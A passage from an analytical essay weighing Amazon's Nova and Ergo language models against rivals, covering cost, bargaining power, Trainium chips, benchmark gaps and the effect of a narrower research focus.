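Amazon's supporters can argue that Nova had different goals from ChatGPT. On this view, it was meant to give customers a cheap option, make Amazon less dependent on its suppliers, and bring business to a cloud that earns money whichever model wins. Fortune (2024) warned at the launch that it would be "a long time" before anyone could judge the strategy's financial results.

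Nova did best on cost, and Amazon delivered what it had promised for simple, high-volume work. Micro and Lite were among the cheapest models on the market in 2024. In AWS's video search example, a distilled version of Micro replaced a Claude model at a small fraction of the running cost. Fortune (2024) described the Nova models as likely the cheapest choice on Bedrock.

There is less evidence that Nova gave Amazon bargaining power, and it is unclear whether it ever got Amazon a better price from Anthropic. A buyer gains bargaining power when it has an alternative it could switch to. Nova was an alternative for simple tasks, which may have helped Amazon negotiate over Anthropic's small models. It was not an alternative for Kiro or Rufus if Amazon's own engineers thought it was not good enough for them. OpenAI's arrival on Bedrock probably strengthened Amazon's position more, because Amazon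 could then credibly threaten to use GPT instead of Claude.

The argument about the cloud is the strongest one for Amazon as a company. In July 2025, Jassy told investors that the costs of the largest AI developers would shift from training models towards running them, and that Trainium offered 30% to 40% better value than other chips, according to Fortune (2025). Taken literally, this means the same work would cost 23% to 29% less:

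saving = 1 − 1/(1 + improvement)

Not all investors were convinced. Three months later, Mark Shmulik of the research firm Bernstein said AWS was in "last place" among the cloud companies in AI. But the commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 support Jassy's argument, and The Next Web reported that Amazon's chips had become a business worth several billion dollars.

That success did not depend on Nova. Anthropic would still have needed chips, and OpenAI would still have needed data centres, if Amazon had never built a model. A cloud company that profits whichever company's models succeed has, if anything, less reason to build its own. Axios listed three strengths that AWS was presenting to customers and investors: a choice of models, its own chips, and close integration with companies' systems. Amazon's own models appeared only last in the list of model choices.

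In December 2025, Jassy gave one reason why the models and chips belong together, citing "the advantages of optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure". A company that trains its own models learns what its next chip needs and can adapt the models and chips to each other. Ergo's speed on Amazon's hardware is some evidence for this. But Amazon could have learned much of this from Anthropic, a customer that also trains large models on Trainium.

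Amazon's own statements also conflict with the claim that Nova was only meant to be cheap. The company advertised "frontier intelligence" in 2024 and presented Premier as a model for complex tasks. In 2026, DeSantis hoped to close the gap with the leaders within a year. A spokesperson responding to the July reports called AI models "one of the most important things we're working on". Nova may still have met the more modest goals its defenders describe.

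### Ergo as a test of focus

If Amazon's models were weak because it was building too many, a team that concentrated on one should have done better. Abbeel's Frontier Model Research team spent about 11 months concentrating on one model, Ergo, which handles only text and specialises in programming and agents. Amazon stopped developing most of its image and video models while the team worked on Ergo.

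The result, Ergo, was Amazon's best model so far and the first since Nova 2 to bring the company closer to the leaders, which gives the case for focus some support. But most developers' models improved greatly in 2026, so Ergo's improvement over last year's model is weak evidence, and its position relative to the leaders is more informative.

Raschka calculated that Ergo was about six months behind the best public closed models when it came out. A rough comparison puts Nova 2 Pro at least seven months behind in software engineering. In December 2025, it fixed 61.5% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, but Amazon's report from that April had already listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 62.3%. By the same method, Premier was at least six months behind, because it scored below the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

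These delays come from different measures, and the two for Nova are minimums from a single test, but they don't suggest that concentrating on one model brought Amazon much closer to the frontier. It may only have restored roughly the position Amazon had held a year earlier and then lost. Even that was an achievement given how fast rivals were moving, and Ergo, unlike Nova 2 Pro, was on general sale.

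Ergo also did worse than the leading closed models on the kind of test Prasad had asked for. Amazon had kept the tasks in the main part of FMR-Bench out of Ergo's training data, and Claude Opus 5.5 still beat Ergo on them by almost 20 points. Amazon can therefore no longer attribute the whole gap to contaminated public benchmarks.

Ergo is a seriously flawed test of whether a narrower focus improves Amazon's models, because the reorganisation that narrowed the product list also replaced Prasad with DeSantis, put Abbeel in charge of the research and moved the models into the same group as the chips. If Ergo is better than Nova would have been, any of these changes could be the reason. Amazon could help to separate their effects by publishing how many people and how much computing power went into Premier, Nova 2 Pro and Ergo, but it has not done so.

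Amazon also changed its target by releasing Ergo as an open-weight model. It saw "a miss in the market" for American open-weight models, as quoted in Reuters' *Amazon Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model, Faster Chip* (2026). Ergo's closest competitors are therefore models such as Kimi, and it can succeed in that market without matching Claude or GPT. This makes it easier for Ergo to find users than it was for Premier, a closed model that competed with better closed models.

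The next models from Abbeel's team should be a better test of whether making too many products held Nova back, provided Amazon keeps its product list short and its leaders in place. If the delay then shrinks from six months to two or three, breadth will look like a large part of Nova's problem. If the delay does not shrink, the cause is more likely something the reorganisation did not change, such as how many of its chips Amazon is willing to keep for itself when Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay for them.
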